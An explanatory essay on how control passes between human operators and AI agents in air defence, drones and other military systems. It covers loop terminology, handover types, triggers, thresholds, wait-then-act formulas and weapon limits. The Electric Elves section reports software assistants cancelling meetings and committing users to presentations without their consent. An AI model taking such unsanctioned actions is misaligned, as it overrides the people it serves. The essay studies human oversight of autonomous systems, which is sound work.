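# Handing control between people and AI agents in urgent security and defence operations

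## What it means to hand over control

Crews can switch many weapons and cyber-defence systems between modes during an operation. In one mode a person approves each action, and in another the software acts by itself. Engineers call this design "adjustable autonomy". Switching between these modes is a handover of control, and in air defence or drone warfare it may take seconds. Much of the vocabulary for handovers comes from research on automated cars, so some of it has to be adapted for military use.

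For example, a crew might guard an airbase against drones with a radar, cameras and automatic guns. On an ordinary night, the software detects an object, classifies it as a drone or something else, and proposes a shot, which an operator approves or refuses. Then sixty drones arrive within four minutes. That leaves four seconds for each proposal, so the crew commander switches the guns to automatic. Until further notice, they may fire at anything the software classifies as an attack drone inside a sector marked on the map. The operator watches, with a stop button within reach. Ten minutes later, few drones remain, the pilot of a friendly helicopter asks to land, and the commander again requires human approval for each shot.

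The case is hypothetical, but the equipment is plausible. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen robotic gun turrets near Kyiv that use computer vision against jet-powered attack drones. The pressure on the crew is also real. In Shephard Media's *Ukraine experience forces rethink of counter-UAS doctrine*, an account of a panel at an arms fair, the French analyst Élie Tenenbaum says that dozens of drones flew over a busy battlefield five years ago and thousands do in Ukraine now. Johannes Pinl, who heads the defence company MARSS, told the panel that against hundreds of targets "the human in the loop is the bottleneck". Pinl has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and a weapons company sponsored the article. Colonel François-Régis Dabas of the French Army objected on the same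 panel that trust in a machine must come from testing, certification and training, and cannot be the starting point.

Operational control is the power to start, change or stop an action while there is still time to change it. On the ordinary night, the operator has the power to start each shot. During the attack, the software has that power and the operator can only stop it from firing. Nobody has operational control over a burst once it has left the barrel, whatever the mode.

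Operational control is a narrow notion. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* uses a broader definition from a NATO research group, under which people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to bring about a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one. An earlier NATO team had split human control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose among the possible courses of action, means to alter the system's behaviour, time to use those means, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do. Operational control covers little more than the means and the time. An operator who has a working stop button but doesn't understand what is on the screen still has operational control. The narrow notion is still useful because it lets an observer say that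 control has moved without first settling whether the person who received it could use it sensibly.

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions itself. The fire-control software at the base is an agent for the ten minutes of the night it spends in automatic mode, when it ranks the incoming drones, aims, fires, checks the result and goes on to the next. For the rest of the night it only proposes shots, which makes it a decision-support system, meaning software that finds or recommends options and leaves the formal choice to a person.

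A handover is any transfer of operational control between a person and a machine, in either direction. The machine need not be an AI agent; it can be an old automatic gun that follows fixed rules. Not all sources use the term for both directions. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on joint work between people and AI, uses "handover" only for transfers that a person makes to the AI, and "takeover" for transfers to a person that the AI initiates.

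### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses three phrases. "Human in the loop" means the machine acts only after a person approves the action. "Human on the loop" means it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Human out of the loop" means it acts and no person can approve or stop the individual action.

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, reproduced by Gao and colleagues, defines the borders more exactly. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in what the human learns about the action. The computer always reports to the human at level 7 and ignores the human altogether at level 10.

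At level 6, a person is on the loop because they have a veto window, the time in which they can stop an action that the machine is about to take. How much the person can stop depends on its length. Suppose the guns at the base fire half a second after the software has classed a target. The operator can't stop that shot, but can stop the next one and the twenty after it. The operator is out of the loop for any single shot but on the loop for the engagement as a whole, so a claim that the system "has a human on the loop" could be true only of the engagement.

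For the same reason, the phrases describe a moment in an operation better than they describe a weapon. The base's guns went from "in" to "on" and back in ten minutes with no change to the hardware. The label for a fielded weapon also depends on how it is operated. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, the label could change within one flight, because operators largely piloted it and had to give up control only at the final dive.

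Defence ministries need official categories for whole weapons in order to approve and buy equipment. Hardware also sets limits that procedure can't remove. If a munition has no radio link after launch, for example, nobody can be on the loop while it searches. But a whole-weapon label covers only the modes that are possible, so nobody can tell from it which mode the crew was using when something went wrong, and that can be the point in dispute. After a 2021 UN report described possible autonomous attacks by Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts took the weapon to have been fully autonomous, while the manufacturer maintained that a human operator performs its strike missions.

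Boardman and McNeish criticise the loop for a different reason, which is that it draws attention to the person at the console and away from everyone who shaped the action earlier. They list conditions under which live supervision does not work at all, such as when an enemy jams the link, a close-range defence has to respond too fast, or there are more systems than people to watch them. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by setting limits on area, time and behaviour and conditions for breaking off. Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a machine to act within stated limits, and the sector on the commander's map is a simple form of it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and struck its own target but depended on a map that people had drawn. People still had control through the map,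 but the value of that control depended on how well the map still matched the ground when the drone arrived.

### Control divided by function

Control can be divided between people and AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may automate most of its sensing but leave nearly all decisions to people.

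At the airbase, the radar and cameras gather information and the software analyses it before, during and after the attack. Aiming and firing are mechanical throughout. When the commander switches to automatic fire, the software takes over only the decision whether to shoot at a given object, and the crew regains only that decision when it takes back control. The crew still relies on the software's classifications. If the software has classed the helicopter as a drone, the operator now has the authority to refuse the shot but still sees the wrong label.

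Other operations divide the functions between people and machines differently. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, selected the final target groups on their screens. Within those groups, the drones could pick out and rank targets by computer vision. They could also correct their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on impact. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI agents that plan and test courses of action as well as carry them out. When such an agent only drafts options for a commander, no weapon changes mode, but the machine does much of the analysis and some of the selection.

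Two cautions apply to the four-function model. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes a person's work as well as replacing part of it, and can add new demands for coordination. An operator who no longer approves shots, for example, now has to monitor the machine that does. More automation also need not mean less human control. Gao and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats the two as separate dimensions and criticises one-dimensional scales, such as the ten levels, for assuming that more of one means less of the other. Better automatic tracking at the base, for instance, could give the operator more time to decide on each shot.

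### Four kinds of handover

Handovers can be sorted by just two facts, who starts the transfer and who has control afterwards. Lu and de Winter used these to build a four-way grid for cars in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (2015). Gao and colleagues present the same grid in a form they attribute to *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* (McCall and colleagues, 2019). The examples in the table are military.

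| Who starts it | Who gains control | Term in Gao and colleagues | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | Handover | The commander switches the guns to automatic fire |
| Machine | Person | Takeover | The software cannot class an object and passes the shot to the operator |
| Person | Person | Human override | The commander takes back the approval of each shot |
| Machine | Machine | Agent override | A fighter pulls itself out of a dive after its pilot has lost consciousness |

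An override is a handover started by the side that gains control, so the last two rows are overrides. Lu and de Winter call such transfers active, because whoever starts one is usually ready for what comes next. In the other two rows, the side giving up control starts the handover, whether or not the receiver is ready. Lu and de Winter call these transfers passive. The risk is greatest when a machine passes control to a person who was not expecting it, and Lu and de Winter suggest that this is why most driving-simulator experiments have tested that case. When a person passes control to a machine, the machine does not need time to become alert, but the commander has to know whether it can cope with this particular attack. People who override a machine are not always ready either. A driver may seize the wheel because the automation has just failed, and a gun crew may hit the stop button for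 the same reason, without a plan for what to do next.

Agent overrides are rare, and Gao and colleagues confine them to cases where the human is performing very badly. Lu and de Winter would allow a machine to act without consent only where a person would otherwise come to harm, as when a driver has a heart attack. The diving fighter meets that condition. A gun that switched itself to automatic because its operator was slow would be much harder to justify this way, since it may wrongly kill someone on one side while preventing harm to the other.

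The grid comes from road traffic, where, unlike in war, nobody is trying to cut the driver off from the car. If an enemy jams the link to a drone and its software carries on alone, the enemy has caused the transfer, the software has begun to steer, and the pilot has not given up control willingly. By the definition, this is a machine override. But the drone's designers and commanders permitted it in advance, and the pilot had already lost the ability to steer. Military handovers often involve such prior permission, given hours or years before the event that triggers the transfer.

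Not every intervention is a handover, either. Lu and de Winter do not count it as one when a driver changes the set speed of a cruise control without turning it off. Similarly, a commander who narrows the firing sector while the guns stay on automatic is using a power he or she already had.

### Who acts and who is responsible

Suppose the helicopter arrives early and the guns shoot it down while they are still on automatic. The software selected the target and fired. The commander chose the mode and marked the sector, the operator had the stop button, and an official had earlier accepted the classifier's error rate. The handover changed who was acting, but did not by itself change who is responsible. Software cannot be court-martialled, and British defence policy, as Boardman and McNeish quote it, keeps responsibility for the use of such systems with humans.

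Conversely, a person can carry the blame without having any real power. Boardman and McNeish use the term nominal human control for an arrangement in which someone is present mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or means to affect the outcome. A milder version of this problem occurs in cars. McCall and colleagues divided a transition into the first alert, the handover phase and the return to automated control, asked what the driver and the system were each responsible for at every stage, and interviewed insurers. They found gaps between legal liability for accidents and the awareness expected of the driver.

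When a commander authorises a strike in advance, circumstances can change before it happens, making responsibility harder to assign. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance had found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and strike unlawfully, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who chose the original formation as the target is responsible.

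A switch like the one at the airbase therefore leaves three questions open. The first is when control should move, and whether a person, a timer or a measurement should trigger the transfer. The second is whether the side that receives control can use it. A human needs enough time and understanding of the situation to do more than press a button. The third is whether the operator or the software makes the decision when the operator approves a shot at an object that the software has already found, classified and ranked first.

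## Rules for deciding when control should move

In the airbase example, the commander chose when to switch the guns to automatic fire. A designer could also build that choice into the software. Johnson (2025) calls a system adaptable if people start the changes of control, and adaptive if the system starts them in response to a trigger, which can be an event or a measurement. Most of the triggers discussed today are more than thirty years old. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) covered critical events, the pilot's workload, signals from the pilot's body and models of the pilot's performance. They conceded that design advice rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, because there was little evidence on whether pilots could use such systems efficiently.

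Most of these triggers are meant to keep the operator's workload within a range. De Greef and Arciszewski point out in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because the operator's attention slips. Control therefore has to move in both directions, so a rule for handing it over needs a matching rule for returning it.

### What can start a handover

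The simplest rule is to let the operator decide when to switch. This needs no sensors, and the operator knows that control has moved. However, de Greef and Arciszewski object that an overloaded operator will very likely neglect the extra task of switching. People also tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, according to research cited in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). A commander watching the operator may notice the strain sooner, but would probably also need independent measurements.

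An event such as a mass attack is easier to observe. On a warship, the time left to act usually corresponds to a distance, so the software can watch for an object that crosses a line. De Greef and Arciszewski give as examples a hostile missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain distance, and an aircraft that is still unidentified at the "identification safety range". If many objects attack at once, the software can count them and estimate how complex they are to handle. This trigger responds to outside events without waiting for the operator's body to react. But somebody has to foresee the event and draw the line in the right place, and the line gives no information about the crew. An approaching aircraft is at the same distance whether the operator has overlooked it or is deliberately holding fire because a mistake would have such grave consequences.

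Falling performance seems a more direct sign that the operator needs help. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a rule under which the machine takes over some of the work when performance drops below a threshold. In laboratories, experimenters often measure performance on a second, artificial task, but nobody can add one to a real air-defence watch. The software there has to judge performance on the operator's main task, and during an attack nobody knows for certain which decisions are correct. Reaction times are available, but de Greef and Arciszewski found them of limited use as the only measure. They suggest instead that the software keep its own assessment of every object and compare it with the operator's. A growing difference may mean that the operator has fallen behind, or that the operator has spotted a mistake by the software. In the second case, a handover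 would give control to the software when it is wrong.

Bodily signs include brain activity, heart rate and pupil width. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes work in air traffic management in which readings of electrical brain activity triggered automated help, which reduced controllers' workload at demanding times. These signs lag, because the body reacts to a heavier load only after it arrives. People can also compensate by trying harder, so their readings show a high load while they are still performing well. A system that reacts to the readings alone then takes work away from someone who is coping.

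Low machine confidence usually moves control from the software to a person. The software assigns a probability to its classification and passes on any case below a set value. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an earlier technique that used uncertainty as the only reason for a transfer. The rule works only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that separates expressed confidence from the ability to tell one's correct judgements from one's errors. A new type of decoy could cause the software to make a confident mistake, and no handover would follow. A low score also does not show that a person is free to look at the case or knows any better. In a confused attack, many objects may fall below the value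 together and all reach the same operator.

The last trigger is a lost link. The software counts the seconds since the operator's last message and treats a long silence as a loss of contact. But the radio may be working while the operator is busy or still thinking. Automatic acknowledgements between radios can distinguish a broken link from a silent operator, though they can't show whether the operator has seen the request. Scerri and colleagues make this point about email, where the sender may not know whether the message was read. Once the link is lost, the machine can only do what someone chose beforehand, which may be to carry on, wait or break off.

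Every measure is ambiguous alone, so de Greef and Arciszewski favour combining them. They combine a measure of performance with a model of the operator's mental load, and add a separate safety net for critical events. Forty objects on the screen and slowing answers are together better evidence of overload than either is alone. However, the airbase crew in my example would find a combined rule harder to predict in the middle of an attack.

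A trigger can also prompt the machine to offer to take control, which the operator accepts or refuses. Parasuraman and colleagues record that the designers of the Pilot's Associate, an American programme for an automated cockpit assistant, envisaged action without the pilot's consent only where a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. A trigger can also transfer only part of the work. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, the machine can take over individual objects and tasks, so that an overloaded operator keeps the work that matters most for understanding the situation.

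### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose the software at the airbase rates the operator's workload from 0 to 100 and takes over the firing decision at 70 (these numbers are invented). The takeover reduces the operator's work, so the reading falls to 45 even though the attack is as heavy as before. If the software returned control whenever the reading was below 70, the operator would have it back within seconds, the reading would climb, and the software would take over again. *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for teams of people and robots, warns of this "yo-yo effect", in which frequent switching itself adds to the workload.

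Engineers prevent this with two thresholds. The software takes control at 70 and returns it only at 40. The takeover alone lowers the reading to 45, so a reading of 40 shows that the attack itself has eased. When the operator resumes the work, the reading rises by about 25 points to 65, which is still below 70. The gap between the thresholds must therefore be larger than the drop the takeover causes.

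An outside measure needs a smaller gap between thresholds, because the number of drones in the sector does not fall merely because the guns have changed mode. The gap only has to cover ordinary fluctuation. The guns might go to automatic at twelve drones and back at four, and a minimum time in each mode would further limit switching. But a wide gap leaves the machine in control after the need has passed. If a friendly helicopter arrives when six drones are left, the guns are still on automatic. The commander therefore needs a way to take control back at any time, whatever the thresholds. *SAHRTA* leaves open how often control should move, since a system that switches too rarely may also bring no benefit.

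### Planning for an answer that does not come

Triggers and thresholds determine when to hand over control, but the receiver may not respond. Scerri and colleagues wrote that earlier research mostly treated a transfer as a single choice, in which the machine either decided or asked a person and waited. They proposed planning a sequence of steps instead, called a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the machine asks a human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides itself. A step marked D postpones the deadline by changing the team's plans, though this has some drawbacks. In HDHA, for example, the machine asks, postpones the deadline, asks again, and then decides itself.

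This idea came from failures in an office. Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California, gave each member of a research group a software assistant. The assistant's hardest task was to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time, and to postpone or cancel the meeting if not. The first version learned from users' past choices what to do and when to ask the user. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the other participants were waiting in the meeting room.

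The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. Performance improved, but one assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost fifty times, five minutes at a time, applying its learned rule correctly but without accounting for the nuisance to everybody else. The software also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised a rule too far.

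A fixed time limit failed partly because users' response times varied. People took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If answers arrive at a constant rate, as the researchers assumed, a five-minute limit leaves time for about 63% of the answers from a desk and 8% of those from a handheld device. The limit also did not depend on how bad the machine's mistake could be.

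The second version used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, to calculate the best next step for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting. It weighed the harm of a wrong cancellation, penalised repeated postponements more heavily and ruled out a fourth postponement. Users could forbid actions, and some barred their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. They could also require the assistant to ask before acting in a given situation. The software avoided any step that could lead to a forbidden state.

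Ten people used this version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the serious mistakes of its predecessor. Most proposals in this field have had less real use, but the users here included the researchers themselves, no comparison group worked without the system, and the worst outcome was a wasted meeting. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistants decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

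Conditions for choosing the presenter at research meetings hardly changed from week to week, and three lines of code for a single wait-then-act strategy gave much the same results as the elaborate calculation. A fixed time limit can be good enough when the same kind of decision recurs under steady conditions.

### How long to wait

The simplest useful strategy is to ask a person, wait until time T, and then let the machine decide. Its expected value, EU(T), follows from a simplified form of an equation in Scerri and colleagues:

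EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt)[Qh − W(t)] dt + e^(−λT)[Qa − W(T)]

Qh and Qa are the quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, on a common scale. W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t, and 1/λ is the human's mean response time. The integral covers the cases in which the human answers before T. The second part covers the remaining cases, which have probability e^(−λT) and in which the machine decides at T.

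To find the best T, compare what one more second of waiting gains and costs. The chance of an answer in that second is about λ, and an answer improves the decision by Qh − Qa, so the gain is λ(Qh − Qa). The cost is the amount by which W rises. It pays to wait as long as the gain is larger. If delay becomes steadily more expensive, with W(t) = ½kt², the cost of a further second is kt, and the best wait is

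T* = λ(Qh − Qa)/k

This example uses invented numbers for one ambiguous object over the airbase: Qh = 10, Qa = 6, a mean response time of 8 seconds and k = 0.05. The best wait is 10 seconds. The operator answers within that time in about 71% of cases, and the machine decides in the rest. The table also shows two variations.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Best wait | Value with best wait | Value if the machine decides at once | Value of always waiting |
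|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response 8 s, machine quality 6 | 10 s | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Mean response 20 s, machine quality 6 | 4 s | 6.4 | 6.0 | −10.0 |
| Mean response 8 s, machine quality 2 | 20 s | 7.1 | 2.0 | 6.8 |

A slower operator gets less time to answer, because each second of waiting is less likely to bring a response. An operator gets more time when the machine performs poorly, because there is more to gain from a human answer.

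The result depends on how the harm from delay grows over time. If every second of delay does the same harm, the comparison between the gain from waiting and the harm never changes, so the machine should either decide at once or wait for as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that where the harm does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, control that has gone to a person should stay there. If delay does no harm until a missile comes too close to intercept, the machine should wait until the last moment when it can still act. The distance lines on a warship approximate that rule.

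The same calculation can show whether gaining more time is worthwhile. Suppose that nobody has answered after 10 seconds, and that the crew can return the harm from further delay to its starting rate, as a ship might by turning away from the threat. The crew is then back in its original position, where waiting was worth 7.7 and an immediate machine decision 6.0. Turning away is worthwhile if the resulting loss is less than the difference of 1.7. If that loss never grew, the same reasoning would apply again after every 10 seconds and the ship would keep turning away forever, which is much the same error the assistant made when it postponed a meeting almost fifty times.

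Scerri and colleagues also tested how often longer plans are useful, by randomly generating teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers on a computer. In 70% of cases, the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to leave the decision with the best decision-maker. When delay was very harmful, the best plan in most cases was to give that decision-maker a brief chance and then act. Longer plans were useful between these extremes. These results show what follows from the model, but its values for response times and the harm from delay were random numbers.

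### Where the assumptions break

The researchers could estimate the quality of the office assistant's decisions from months of ordinary meetings. A gun's classifier faces new drones and decoys, and may perform differently in operation than in tests. Suppose the designers at the airbase believe that Qa is 6 and set the wait at 10 seconds, but Qa is actually 2. They expect a value of 7.7 but get 6.6, slightly less than if the machine had always waited for the operator. The quality of human decisions is uncertain too. Scerri and colleagues assumed that users' answers were always correct, which is reasonable when people are asked about their own plans, but an operator who has to identify a blurred object in a few seconds can be wrong.

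The formula treats an answer as equally likely in every second, including the first, when the operator can't yet have read the question. Designers can replace that assumption with measured response times, but the measurements have to come from people under a similar load. If the designers believed the mean response time at the base was 8 seconds but it is really 20, their 10-second wait yields 5.8, which is worse than letting the machine decide immediately.

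The formula covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the operator's workload. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that sending many decisions to one person reduces the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. If a new proposal arrives every 4 seconds, as in the attack on the airbase, an operator who needs 8 seconds for each can deal with only half of them. If every object had its own 10-second timer, timers would repeatedly expire while the operator was still working through the queue. Most of the later decisions would then go to the machine, even though the operator formally had a chance to answer each one.

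The harm from delay also has to be measured on the same scale as the quality of a decision. Whoever chooses the number k decides in advance how many seconds of danger to the base are as bad as a given risk of shooting down the friendly helicopter. Outright prohibitions, like those in Electric Elves, can avoid this problem in some cases. A commander could forbid automatic fire at anything the size of a helicopter, whatever the formula recommends, but an enemy aircraft of that size would then get through if nobody answered.

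The formula assumes that nobody manipulates the trigger, which is the assumption that worries me least in an office and most in a war. An enemy who jams the link makes a human answer impossible, so λ falls to zero and T* falls with it. Under the formula, the machine should then decide at once. An enemy who also has a decoy that fools the classifier can give the machine control just when its judgement is worst. The designers could make the machine hold fire whenever the link is lost, but attackers could then jam the link to get through unopposed, and an enemy could trigger any other fixed response to a lost link in the same way.

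Other triggers have the same weakness. An opponent can use cheap decoys to push the number of objects, and with it the operator's workload, over a threshold. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* lists adaptive automation among the applications to examine for attacks on systems that read bodily signals. Using two thresholds stops control from switching back and forth when a measurement fluctuates by chance, but an opponent who knows both values can try to push the measurement past them. Varying the thresholds would make them harder to exploit, but it would also make the system harder for its own crew to predict.

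### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies these ideas to current AI, but the evidence is very uneven. In a research agenda that reports no experiments, Mirsky and colleagues propose transfer-of-control strategies for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Such an agent would need rules for acting, asking for information, seeking permission and returning control. Mirsky and colleagues argue that the older models must account for uncertain tool results, whether an action can be undone, permissions, and whether a person is available. Reversibility matters a great deal for the formula above, which assumes that the machine's decision is final. An agent that could take a reversible step while it waited would have another way to gain time.

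In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) used a computer to simulate a "co-learning" model, in which a person and an AI agent learn from each other while the agent's authority changes. The agent's authority rises with the person's trust in it and with their shared understanding of the situation, and falls with uncertainty about the environment. The weights in their example are 0.45 for trust, 0.35 for shared understanding and 0.25 for uncertainty.

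The model was applied to planning a hypothetical strike, in which a cyber attack would disable a coastal city's air-defence network for an hour. The person and the agent had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Both learned during the first half hour, and the model increased the agent's authority cautiously. Then trust collapsed and the model withdrew that authority abruptly. The score for the balance between harm and advantage was positive for only 44% of the planning period, so the strike would have had to be delayed, replanned or abandoned.

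Maathuis and Cools regard this as evidence that the model reproduces what military doctrine would require, but I doubt it shows that much. They state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but with their weights and starting values, even an uncertainty of 1 would not outweigh trust and shared understanding in the authority equation. Authority could fall only after trust or shared understanding had dropped. The low score also results partly from the design, because the model makes the military advantage depend on the agent's authority. It is not obvious why a disabled air-defence network should be worth less when the planning software has less authority.

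When the person's mental load passes a safety threshold, the model reduces the agent's authority and slows the flow of tasks. Most adaptive systems would instead give the machine more to do. The reasoning is that an overloaded person can't supervise a powerful agent properly. The model's approach may suit the planning of a strike, which can wait. It would not work for the crew at the airbase, who can't slow down the drones and would have more work with less automation.

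Pilots have tried out at least part of a third proposal. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR-SKY, a test system built around a flight simulator by researchers at the defence company Thales, the research centre of the French air force academy and the US Air Force's research laboratory. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missiles. Each flew twice without assistance, twice with an autopilot for height and heading that the pilot could switch on, and twice with an AI that recommended when it should take over. The pilot could accept or reject each recommendation.

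| Condition | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot switched on by the pilot | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommends a takeover | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The averages favour the AI's recommendations, but most of the improvement came with the ordinary autopilot. Paul and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and report neither the number of participants nor a statistical test of the differences. They list the AI condition last in each round of flights. If participants flew in that order, on a mission that stayed largely the same, practice would have improved results most in the AI condition. Unlike the autopilot, the AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a well-timed recommendation.

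STAR-SKY also has a mode in which the AI takes control by itself when predefined criteria are met. The developers intend this mode for emergencies that leave a pilot too little time to choose. Their experiment did not include it, so there are no results on how pilots would cope with a takeover they had not accepted.

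## Giving control to the machine in air defence, aircraft and drones

A machine given control can have one of three forms of authority. It may need a person to approve each action, it may act unless a person vetoes the action, or it may act freely within limits a person set beforehand. A small attack drone may switch from one form to another in the last seconds of its flight if its radio link fails.

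### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

Approval and veto, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, can look almost the same on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, the machine acts only under veto.

Suppose the software at the airbase has classed forty objects as attacking drones, but four of them are friendly aircraft (the numbers are invented). The operator has time to check only twenty, but judges those correctly. If the guns need the operator's approval to fire, the twenty unchecked objects fly on, and on average eighteen of them are attacking drones. If the guns fire unless the operator vetoes it, they fire at all twenty, and on average two are friendly. The operator is equally fast and accurate in both cases, so the arrangement only determines which kind of mistake follows from overload.

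Human factors specialists call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air-power conference, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer consent because it keeps the operator actively engaged, which should reduce automation bias. Their preference does not apply when there is almost no time to respond. The essay proposes experiments but reports none, so the preference rests on earlier research into supervision.

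| | Approval of each action | Action unless vetoed | Free action within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | What this object is, what is near it and whether the rules permit an attack | The same, and that the machine is about to act | What could enter the area during the whole period, and how the machine would treat it |
| Last chance to intervene | The moment of approval, unless the crew can call the weapon off in flight | The end of the veto window, with the same exception | Activation, or the last working contact with the machine |
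| If nobody responds | The machine does not act | The machine acts | The machine carries on until it reaches a limit |

The usual limits on a machine's control are an area, a duration, a type of target and a number of shots. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how the American military used these limits in older weapons. In the designs he discusses, the software compared whatever it sensed with a library of approved targets and did not attack anything that was not in the library. The size of the search area and the length of the search restricted the weapon further.

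These limits were sufficient for CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored to the sea floor, listened for submarines, and in a war would have released a torpedo at a Soviet one without human approval. It ignored surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. The people who laid the mine could therefore predict nearly everything that might come within its range.

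Prediction is harder when both the weapon and the target move. The navy's anti-ship Tomahawk missile, fielded a few years later, flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the elapsed time. A ship at 30 knots can be anywhere within 5 nautical miles after 10 minutes, an area of about 79 square nautical miles. After 20 minutes, the radius is 10 nautical miles and the area is about 314 square nautical miles. The person who fired the missile would have to know about every other ship in that area.

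The Pentagon gave up one such weapon because of this problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target that matched one in its library. Work reports that it passed its tests but never entered service, because defence leaders thought the risk of an unintended attack was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A radio link would have let a person step in, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

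The larger the area the software searches, the more likely it is to make a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two harmless lorries in every square mile and the software mistakes one in a hundred for a launcher. If it examines all 124 lorries in 62 square miles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹²⁴, or about 71%. In a quarter of that area, the chance is about 27%. A limit of one shot would cap the damage at one lorry, but it would not make that shot any more likely to be right. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If a common type of local lorry looks like a launcher, the software may mistake nearly all of them for launchers.

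Something also has to enforce the limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an American design for autonomous satellites, evaluated in simulation. The operator picks a trained neural network to steer the satellite and sets safety limits. Separate software checks every action the network proposes and either passes it on or changes it into a safe one. An operator who still dislikes the result can override the network with scripted commands.

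The checking software in this design handles 14 constraints at once, on matters such as motion, power and temperature. The researchers found that networks trained alongside it came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalised them for each correction it made. Software can calculate a satellite's distance from another object. A rule against attacking civilian vehicles would be much harder to enforce, because the checker would first have to recognise the vehicle and could make the same mistake as the software it was checking.

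### How an air defence fires by itself

Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, can carry out an engagement from detection to launch without human action. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), written by a US Navy commander, describes the steps.

Before deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it may meet in the region. The operators turn these into "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. A rule can refer to an object's position, altitude, speed, heading and identity, its answer to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. For example, a hypothetical rule could make the system engage any object in the air that is within 20 kilometres, approaching at more than 250 metres per second and not answering as a friend. The operators enter the rules at a console and should revise them when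 the ship moves to a region with different threats.

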